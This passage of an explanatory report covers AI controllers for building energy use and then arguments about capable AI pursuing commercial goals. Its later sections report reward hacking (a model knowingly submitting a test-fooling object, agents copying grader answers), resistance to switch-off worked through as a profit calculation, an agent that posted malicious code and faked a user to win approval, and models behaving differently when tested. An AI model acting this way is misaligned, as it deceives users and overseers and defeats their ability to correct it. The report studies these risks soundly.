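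Jerant and colleagues suggest using satisfaction scores to find doctors with consistently very low ratings, who may be burnt out or communicate badly, instead of paying every doctor to score higher. Doctors would then have much less incentive to optimise for the score. A chatbot company could similarly investigate versions with unusually poor ratings without automatically launching the best-rated one, though it would need some other test to catch a version that gets high ratings by flattering users.

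## Trials of AI that cuts energy use in buildings and data centres

Saving energy looks like the safest of the ordinary goals, because owners want to use less electricity and a meter reading doesn't depend on whether anyone is pleased. The risk lies in what the meter doesn't measure, such as whether the people in the building are warm enough and have fresh air.

Most energy-saving controllers repeat the same cycle every few minutes. Sensors measure temperatures, water flow and power use. A model predicts what will happen under different set-points, which are target values such as the chilled-water temperature. The controller picks the set-points with the best predicted score, and the ordinary equipment adjusts its valves, pumps and fans to reach them.

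The two main designs are model predictive control and reinforcement learning. Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the building to plan several hours ahead, and replans as new measurements arrive. Reinforcement learning in these systems relies on past data or on practice in a simulator. In both designs, the designer has to decide how much weight to give comfort relative to energy use.

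### Comfort as a penalty or as a limit

Suppose heating a room costs $2 an hour and keeps it from being 4 degrees colder than people want. The designer adds a penalty to the score for each degree-hour, which is one hour at one degree too cold.

| Penalty per degree-hour | Cost of heating for an hour | Penalty for an hour without heating | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | $2.00 | $1.60 | Heating off |
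| $0.60 | $2.00 | $2.40 | Heating on |
| $0.60, after electricity prices rise by a quarter | $2.50 | $2.40 | Heating off |

With the lower penalty, a controller that works perfectly lets people get cold. The last row shows that a penalty that was high enough when the designer chose it can become too low even if nobody changes the software.

A hard limit doesn't depend on prices. If the room must not fall short at all, the controller heats it whether that costs $2 an hour or $20. But if the heater can make up only 3 of the 4 degrees, no setting meets the limit, so the designer has to specify in advance what the controller should do in that case.

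*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty for discomfort with a hard limit on it, using a detailed simulation of a Belgian house with a heat pump. The study tried twelve penalties, the largest 100 times the smallest. With the smallest penalties, the best score came from not heating at all, which left the house an average of about 7 degrees outside the comfort range for two weeks. The next table shows results for the largest penalty and for a hard limit.

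| Controller | Energy (kWh per square metre) | Discomfort (degree-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard controller without forecasts | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive control, largest penalty | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Predictive control, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, largest penalty | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, hard limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |

The temperature limit reduced discomfort but increased energy use. The controllers still broke it, which was unavoidable because the house sometimes started outside the allowed range and had no cooling. Both methods therefore turned the limit into a very large penalty. A controller can keep a real room within a temperature limit only if the equipment can heat or cool the room enough. Avoiding one more degree-hour of discomfort took roughly a hundred times as much energy near the hard limit as it did at low penalties.

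Neither approach protects anything the designer leaves out. Suppose the controller also runs the air vents, and warming the outside air they let in costs another 30 cents an hour. If nobody measures air quality, the controller can save the 30 cents by closing the vents. The room stays at the right temperature but the air gets stale, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes.

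Designers often set stricter limits to protect equipment than to keep occupants comfortable. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on trials in real buildings. Most of the papers on predictive control set hard limits for the equipment, but many used only a penalty for uncomfortable indoor temperatures, often to avoid cases where no setting would satisfy every limit. This is a reasonable engineering choice, but it lets the controller sacrifice some of the occupants' comfort for other goals, such as saving energy, while the compressor's safety limits stay fixed.

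### Google's data centres

The best-known result, and one of the oldest, comes from a system that recommended settings to the operators of a Google data centre. Evans and Gao (2016) report in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the site used 40% less energy for cooling with the recommendations on than with them off. This reduced the site's overhead, meaning all the energy that doesn't go to the computers, by 15%. The company illustrated the result with a graph of one typical day of testing. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and others couldn't reproduce it.

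Two years later, the AI system was controlling the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the data centres used about 30% less energy for each unit of cooling than they had in the past, compared with a saving of 12% when direct control began. A comparison with the past is weaker evidence than a test that switches the system on and off, because the weather, the equipment and the computers' workload may have changed.

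Google's system had several safeguards. It discarded any action it rated as low-confidence and checked the rest against a list of limits. The data centre's own control system then checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could take over at any time, and ordinary rules replaced the AI if it broke a limit. Google also kept the system within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings as a result.

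### A campus and a shopping centre

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the building company Trane to adapt Google's method to two sites that were harder than a data centre, which holds few people and has a fairly steady need for cooling. One was a plant that made chilled water for several university buildings. The other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

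Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 rules about what it was allowed to do. For each one, it predicted energy use and 24 other readings, such as temperatures and flow rates. It removed the combinations likely to push a reading past its limit. It then usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Sometimes it tried a less certain option to learn from it.

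The team used limits because building managers found it very hard to say how heavily to penalise a given breach. The managers also struggled to write the limits down. They could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, which at times left the controller with no allowed action, so the engineers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

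For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's usual controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and the readings stayed within their limits about as often as under the usual controller. Trane's controller was a demanding baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial.

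These are among the most convincing results for an energy-saving AI, but they have two weaknesses. The researchers dropped the first two hours after each handover, but a building's walls and floors can store heat for longer than that, so one controller may have left some of its cooling to the other. The score also covered only the chilled-water plant, so it would not count extra work by fans elsewhere in the buildings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that two live experiments are not the same as a broad and lasting rollout.

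### Newer trials

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that a team in China tested in 2024 on the air-cooling units of two server rooms in a commercial data centre. The team trained it entirely on records of past operation, without a simulator. Its score penalised high temperatures instead of setting hard limits. Over 2,000 hours, the air going to the servers never exceeded its temperature limit, so a penalty can work well when the designers set it high enough.

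The reported savings range from 14% to 21%. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from comparing a day or two in autumn with a few hours in May, while comparisons within May gave 14–18%. The percentages also cover only the cooling units' power, which is small compared with the servers'. In one room, it fell from about 24 kilowatts to 20, while the servers used more than 550.

The controller saved energy mostly by slowing the fans, but it also opened the cold-water valves slightly more. This can make the chillers that supply the water use more energy, which the reported saving doesn't include. The controller's score included a small penalty for opening the valves, so the extra energy use was probably modest, but confirming that would require a meter on the chillers.

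A trial in an occupied house in Indiana shows more clearly what people may give up. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran each type of controller for about a month and compared the results with days when the thermostat followed the occupants' settings.

| | Occupants' settings | Predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
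|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, also adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5°C. More than half of the learned controller's apparent saving came from keeping the house colder, which an ordinary thermostat can also do. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.4% for the learned controller's 20.9% saving. The trials took place in different winters, and neither controller was clearly better in either comparison.

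During the month with the learned controller, the occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the house got cold, and the controller quickly began to give comfort more weight. The other two came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had requested for that hour. The requested temperature was a proxy for comfort, so a hard limit based on it wouldn't have prevented those two complaints.

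Mulayim and colleagues also list a month-long Swiss trial, published in 2025, that saved 26–32% against a measured baseline without reducing comfort. The trial covered one residential unit in a larger building, which makes the saving harder to interpret.

### Savings that move next door

If a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in through the walls from the rooms around it, and their heating has to supply more heat. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulated a building over five cold days, with advanced control in only a quarter of it. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%, but heating the rest cost $1.21 more, so the whole building saved 62 cents, or 1.5%.

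For a room with no outside wall, the entire saving is provably an illusion if the price of heat is the same throughout the building and changes slowly. A controller scored only on its own room can therefore do better by drawing heat from neighbouring rooms, even if its sensors and training have no faults. Bing's short experiments had a similar error of scope, but they left out later effects rather than neighbouring rooms. Of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered only part of the building, and none of those accounted for heat drawn from the rest of it when reporting savings.

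Short trials have a similar problem, because a controller can use up the heat stored in the walls and leave the usual system to replace it after the trial. In homes, the average reported cost saving was 57% in trials of less than a week and 22% in longer ones.

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the papers in their review used methods that might give misleading results. The rest compared the controller with real measurements, covered all or most of a building, and lasted at least a week. Their cost savings averaged 16% in homes and 13% in commercial buildings. Advanced controllers seem to save money, but probably less than the most impressive trials suggest.

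### How learned controllers went wrong

Many of the problems in these trials involved measurement. At the sites that Luo and colleagues studied, some sensors got stuck on one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically implausible readings, and others drifted slowly away from the true value. The controller learned to correct for some of the drift. But temperature limits apply to the sensor reading, so if a sensor reads 1 degree too low, a controller can keep the reading within a 25°C limit while the air reaches 26°C.

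In the Indiana house, the learned controller measured the air returning to the heating system, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. After a month, the controller's model implied that sunshine cooled the house, and the model's weight on the heat pump's energy use had fallen to zero. The controller still saved energy, so the savings didn't show that its model was right.

A model can also predict energy use accurately without learning how a controller's settings affect it. Trane's usual controller had rarely changed some of its settings, so an early version of the AI's model learned to ignore them. Its predictions matched past data well but were useless for choosing what to do. The engineers found the fault by altering one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed sensibly.

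Zhan and colleagues lowered the temperature limit on a small test system with 22 servers to make the task harder. Two rival learning methods saved energy by letting the air exceed that limit. The data centre's operator would never have allowed this test on its real servers. Correcting dangerous actions before they reach the equipment seems to help. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes research in which a controller that first imitated past operation and then had its actions corrected where necessary broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties.

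Simulators add another risk. Every reinforcement-learning trial in the 2025 review had trained its controller in a simulator first. If the simulator wrongly shows a room staying warm for hours without heating, training will favour settings that exploit this error, and the real room will be cold. None of the trials described here reports a clear case of this. Zhan's and Luo's teams avoided the risk by training their controllers on real data, though Luo's team had no suitable simulator.

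### When people cut the ventilation

The clearest example of an energy goal that harmed people did not involve AI. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, American ventilation standards in the early and mid-1900s called for about 15 cubic feet of outdoor air per person per minute. After the 1973 oil embargo, energy-saving measures cut this to 5. Reducing ventilation saves energy because there is less outdoor air to heat or cool, but indoor temperature readings don't show the reduction.

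In many buildings, the lower rate proved inadequate for occupants' health and comfort. People reported headaches, tiredness and irritated eyes and throats that eased when they left the building. This pattern became known as sick building syndrome. In 1989, ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes the standard, raised the minimum back to 15 cubic feet, and to 20 for offices.

The cuts weren't the only possible cause, because buildings of that period also had sealed windows and new synthetic materials. Fisk, Mirer and Mendell (2009) combined earlier studies of offices and estimated that halving the outdoor air from about 21 cubic feet to 11 made symptoms roughly 23% more common. Most of that evidence is observational, and when Menzies and colleagues (1993) ran an experiment in four office buildings, changing the outdoor air supply between about 20 and 50 cubic feet had no effect on symptoms.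 Both findings can be true if extra air matters mainly when there is too little of it, as there was after 1973.

People made those cuts, through standards and the way they ran their buildings. A controller with the same goal and control of the vents could make the same cut within minutes in every building that uses it. A limit on carbon dioxide would prevent the worst cuts, because people breathe it out and it builds up when there is too little fresh air. But carbon dioxide is also a proxy for air quality, and measuring it doesn't detect fumes from a new carpet.

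### When savings lead to more use

Economists use the term rebound for the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper to run. A family whose heating bill falls may keep the house warmer, and a company whose cooling gets cheaper may run more computers.

Google's 2016 figures suggest that improving cooling alone has a small effect on a site's total energy use. Suppose a site's computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12. Cutting that overhead by 15% lowers the total from 112 units to 110.2, or by 1.6%. If the company then does 1.6% more computing, it uses as much energy as before. But if electricity makes up a fifth of the cost of computing, the price of computing falls by only about 0.3%. Demand would have to grow five times as much as the price fell to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

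The answer changes where the local grid can't supply any more power. A company with a queue of customers will use the power that the controller saves on cooling to run extra servers, so the site will do more computing but its total energy use will stay the same.

Efficiency across the whole industry matters more than cooling alone. Evans and Gao wrote that Google got about 3.5 times as much computing from the same energy as it had five years earlier. Its energy use would have fallen only if its computing had grown by a smaller factor. Cheaper computing probably contributed to the industry's growth, but so did new products that people wanted, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. The extra warmth or computing may be worth having, so rebound is mainly a problem for an owner or a government that set the goal in order to reduce total energy use.

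### Why the harm has been small so far

The researchers who ran these trials report cold rooms and temperatures outside the set limits, but no injury, illness or damaged equipment. Energy-saving AI may still have caused serious harm that went unreported, because the people who build a controller usually write the report on it, and few offices would record stuffy air as an AI incident.

These systems probably have a good record mainly because they control so little. A system that can only adjust pumps, fans and water temperatures has few ways to hurt anyone, and it can't raise its score by persuading people to want less heating. The equipment's own safety controls also help, and at Google they could reject the AI's instructions. An energy meter reading is also harder to manipulate than a customer's rating.

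The record of these trials is partly due to fast feedback. An overheating server room sets off an alarm within minutes, and the family in Indiana complained on the second day. But people may have headaches from stale air for months without connecting them to the ventilation.

The good record may also reflect how little these systems have been used. A review cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found that only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested it in a real building. Before the Indiana trial, published tests of the method in homes totalled 43 days. Rare harms would have had little time to appear, and slow ones, like those that followed the ventilation cuts, even less.

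## Arguments about far more capable systems with ordinary commercial goals

Some researchers argue that an ordinary goal becomes dangerous once a company gives it to a system that can write software, move money and persuade people, rather than just run a building's cooling. Nobody can test this yet, so they rely on general reasoning and extrapolate from trends in current models.

### Getting what one can measure

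Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings, made one version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). A political campaign can try many messages on a voter and keep whichever wins the vote. It can't use the same trial and error to help the voter work out which candidate would create the society they want, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. The argument has five premises:

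1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure soon and cheaply, and badly for other goals. (Empirical)
2. AI will greatly increase the number of strategies that companies and governments can try, so it will help measurable goals more than the rest. (Empirical, a forecast)
3. Organisations and states that hold back will fall behind those that don't. (Empirical, a forecast)
4. If a system pushes a measure hard enough, the measure stops tracking what people want. (Mathematical under the conditions of the theorems on proxies, but whether real measures meet those conditions is empirical)
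5. People will eventually fail to repair the measures as fast as systems exploit them, because the repairs will also depend on trial and error with measurable goals. (Empirical, a forecast)

Conclusion: measurable goals, and not human intentions, will decide where society goes.

When the goal is profit, Christiano expects companies to earn money at first by serving customers, but eventually mostly by "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". He expects people to get richer for a while, so they may never agree on when things went wrong. In this story, each AI system pursues what its owner measures, so none has to rebel to cause harm.

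*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies a key assumption, that AI widens the gap between easy and hard measurement much more than human institutions do. Current evidence is mixed. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but there is no such check on whether an app improved someone's year. However, language models can now read and rate millions of conversations, which makes some formerly vague goals easier to measure. These ratings are still proxies, though often better ones than clicks.

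### Why a profit goal gives reasons to gain resources

The other main argument concerns what a single capable system would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win any if someone unplugs it, and it could win more with extra computing power. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the idea and added that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The combined argument is:

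1. A future AI system will choose its actions by predicting which of them best serve a goal over a long period. (Empirical)
2. For most goals, more money, more computing power and more time in operation make success likelier. (Mostly logical, though the size of the benefit depends on the situation)
3. The system will be capable enough to recognise this and act on it. (Empirical)
4. Nothing in its goal, training or surroundings will make such actions too costly. (Empirical)

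Conclusion: the system will try to gain resources, keep running and stop people from changing its goal.

Profit fits this argument even better than chess, because money is both the goal and a means to it. Suppose an agent expects to earn $100,000 over the rest of the year, and there is a 20% chance that its owner will switch it off today. If it counts only profit, preventing the switch-off is worth up to $20,000, so a $50,000 penalty for interfering would deter it. If its expected earnings grow tenfold, preventing the switch-off is worth up to $200,000, and the same penalty no longer deters it.

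The example assumes that profit stops when the agent stops running. If the goal is the company's profit and the owner has a better agent ready, the first agent has a reason to accept replacement. Bostrom similarly notes that, for software, preserving the goal may matter more than preserving a particular copy. A modest target doesn't fully remove the problem. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if doing so had no downside for it.

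Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found these arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and tried to formalize them mathematically. A formal model can make the reasoning more precise, but it can't establish that companies will build systems of this kind. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) rejects the argument, and existing chess programs are a good reason to doubt it. They search only through moves on a board, which don't include anything that would prevent them from being unplugged. A cooling controller that only chooses water temperatures is similarly limited, but a language-model agent with email, a bank account and access to its own server is much less so.

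Christiano also describes how the problem could arise without anyone setting a dangerous goal. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence may perform well in order to gain it. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Developers modify successful systems gradually, so they might get one that roughly shares their aims before it can use this strategy.

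### Models that understand what people meant

Omohundro's chess robot takes its goal literally, whereas a modern language model can infer that a shop owner who asks for more profit doesn't want fraud. A more capable model should be even better at predicting what its owner would object to. This ability removes many of the absurd misunderstandings in older stories about AI.

Critics reply that knowing what someone wants is different from pursuing it. Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) give an example from training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing an incomplete set of tests, and used a complete set only to check the results. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests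 peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

In one task, the model was supposed to sort a list. Partway through training, it produced an object that would compare as equal to any correct answer, and in its written reasoning it treated this as a solution. Later it understood the trick better, writing that it was "not solving the problem" but that the tests would accept it, and knowingly submitted it anyway. Weakening the related patterns in the model's internal activity reduced the cheating, which is better evidence than the written reasoning alone.

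The researchers had deliberately left holes in the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial training has this effect. A model's understanding helps when training rewards the model for acting on it. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing the complete tests, it largely stopped cheating, but it quickly started again when they brought back the flawed tests.

### Law, competition and customers who leave

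Large companies have more money and expertise than any individual, and most of them pursue profit. Courts, regulators and competitors still keep many of them useful to the public. AI systems with the same goal could face the same controls, and a system surrounded by equally capable rivals might not benefit from grabbing resources. Bostrom acknowledges that competition may qualify his argument in this way. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) recommends laws and enforcement for AI systems, alongside cooperative goals.

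Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, but argues that enforcement works only while the enforcers understand more than the system they are trying to control. If regulators need AI to keep up, their own systems come under the same pressures. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he adds that delegation may become impossible to reverse. Once 100 billion AI workers run most of the economy, people have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to replace them.

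Companies also employ people who can refuse orders or leak documents, as Frances Haugen leaked Facebook's. A company staffed mostly by AI agents could lose this protection, since language models were less likely than people to refuse to cheat in the experiments by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues. Competition between AI agents doesn't reliably protect customers either, since agents formed cartels in the vending tests.

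Customers provide another check. Facebook's users eventually became less active without its quality signals, so a company that plans ahead has a financial reason to avoid some harmful changes. A more capable profit-maximiser might foresee such losses and treat people better than today's systems do.

But the same foresight would help it find harms that customers don't notice. In Christiano's story, even investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that their money is doing good. People in the flattery experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more, and the other person in the quarrel wasn't a customer, so they couldn't leave. The threat of losing customers therefore works best when users can see the harm, trace it to the product and switch to another one.

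### Trained character

Results in the vending tests were uneven across model versions, which suggests that a model's training affects how it pursues a profit goal. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found similar variation when 13 models worked on data and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. In one task, a model could search a large log for certain records or copy the answers from a file meant for the grader. Rates of such exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

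DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero but had different later training, exploited shortcuts only 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that later training makes a large difference, though that training differed between the two models in more than one way. The true rate behind the 0% result could still be a few per cent, because a few dozen runs can easily miss a rate that low.

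Models that produced almost no exploits on the standard tasks produced more on harder versions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise reports that most of the five models it tested in text games cheated more as difficulty increased. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. Good character may therefore be most reliable on tasks where honest work can still succeed.

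Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, separates ordinary situations from those where an AI could successfully go rogue. His plan is to first get a system to follow instructions where failure is safe. The difficulty is making sure that it also follows them in situations where it must not fail even once. Christiano warns that if companies give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks power.

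Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues are more pessimistic in *The Problem* (2025). They think superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people at everything, will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Their conclusion holds only if good character fails in systems much more capable than any that researchers have tested.

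### Whether harm grows with capability

Older studies found different effects of capability. Pan and colleagues reported in 2022 that in several simulated tasks, more capable systems often scored higher on the proxy but worse on the true goal, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. The same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared language models of two sizes and found about the same amount of over-optimisation in both.

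In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of several sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for words from a reference answer. The table shows the share of answers that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking.

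| Model size (parameters) | Reward for form only | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked less, contrary to a simple version of the extrapolation. But with the first reward, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were still worse than before this training. With the better reward, 26.4% were worse, although the average answer improved.

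*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A panel of strong AI judges rated the larger models' answers higher. However, the panel rejected a growing share of the points that the weaker training judge newly credited, and the rate of growth was similar at every size. Larger reward models aren't a dependable remedy either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and manipulative answers, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

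These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and parameter count is a rough guide to ability. Total harm can also rise while the rate of hacking falls. If the rate falls from 42.6% to 18.3% but companies use the system ten times as much, the number of hacked answers more than quadruples. Companies may also give more capable models harder tasks, which seem to lead to more cheating. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls the problem a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models. Its evidence comes from simple grid-based tasks, so this is only a reasonable hypothesis.

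### Christiano's warning and an opposing view

Christiano returned to the subject in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

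Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports why this warning applies to ordinary goals. Training on human ratings rewards a system for getting a high score, not for helping people, and systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. This is one incident in a test, but it shows an agent treating a person as an obstacle to a task that didn't require harming anyone.

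In an interview published a week later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He was speaking as a private citizen, although he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The figures are personal judgements. He changed his mind partly because of the recent run of mathematical results, which are evidence of how fast capability is growing but not much evidence of what capable systems will pursue. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but does not think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

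Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect a different kind of failure. They gave models the same tasks many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is consistent error in one direction, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Suppose an agent should pay a refund in 100 identical cases. If it refuses 90 of them, 90% of its squared error comes from bias. If it refuses 10 at random, 90% comes from variance.

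Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Larger models became more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers therefore expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. This counts against the premise that capable systems will follow one goal over long periods.

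It is weaker evidence against harm from commercial goals. The ten random refusals in the example all save the company money, so even inconsistent errors can raise the score. Hägele and colleagues say that their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals relatively more important.

### Observations that would count for or against

The extrapolation makes several predictions that researchers could check before anyone builds a superintelligent system.

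| Question | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does more capability make the same goal more harmful? | With the same training, stronger models earn more and leave customers worse off | Harm keeps falling as models improve, including on hard tasks |
| Does a profit goal lead to resource-seeking? | Agents secretly acquire accounts, computing power or copies that their work doesn't need | Agents accept replacement even when it would reduce profit and they could prevent it |
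| Do capable agents pursue one goal over long periods? | Their errors increasingly serve the score | Their errors lower the score as often as they raise it |
| Can people repair bad measures in time? | Each new measure fails sooner than the last | People find and fix failures faster, despite harder tasks |

GPT-6.2 Astra spent little in the real-business trial, which is weak evidence against resource-seeking, but the trial was too short to show how an agent would act if it had a successful company to protect.

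Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano's warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. This makes good test results weaker evidence of safety, but it would be unfair to treat them as proof of concealment while also treating bad results as proof of danger.

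Measurements inside the model could help separate the two explanations. During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly asked their model to assess a fixed set of solutions and examined its internal activity as it answered. Its answers predicted later cheating while visible cheating was still rare. If similar checks found no increase in commercial agents' readiness to exploit their objectives as they became more capable, that would be stronger evidence against the extrapolation than good conduct alone.
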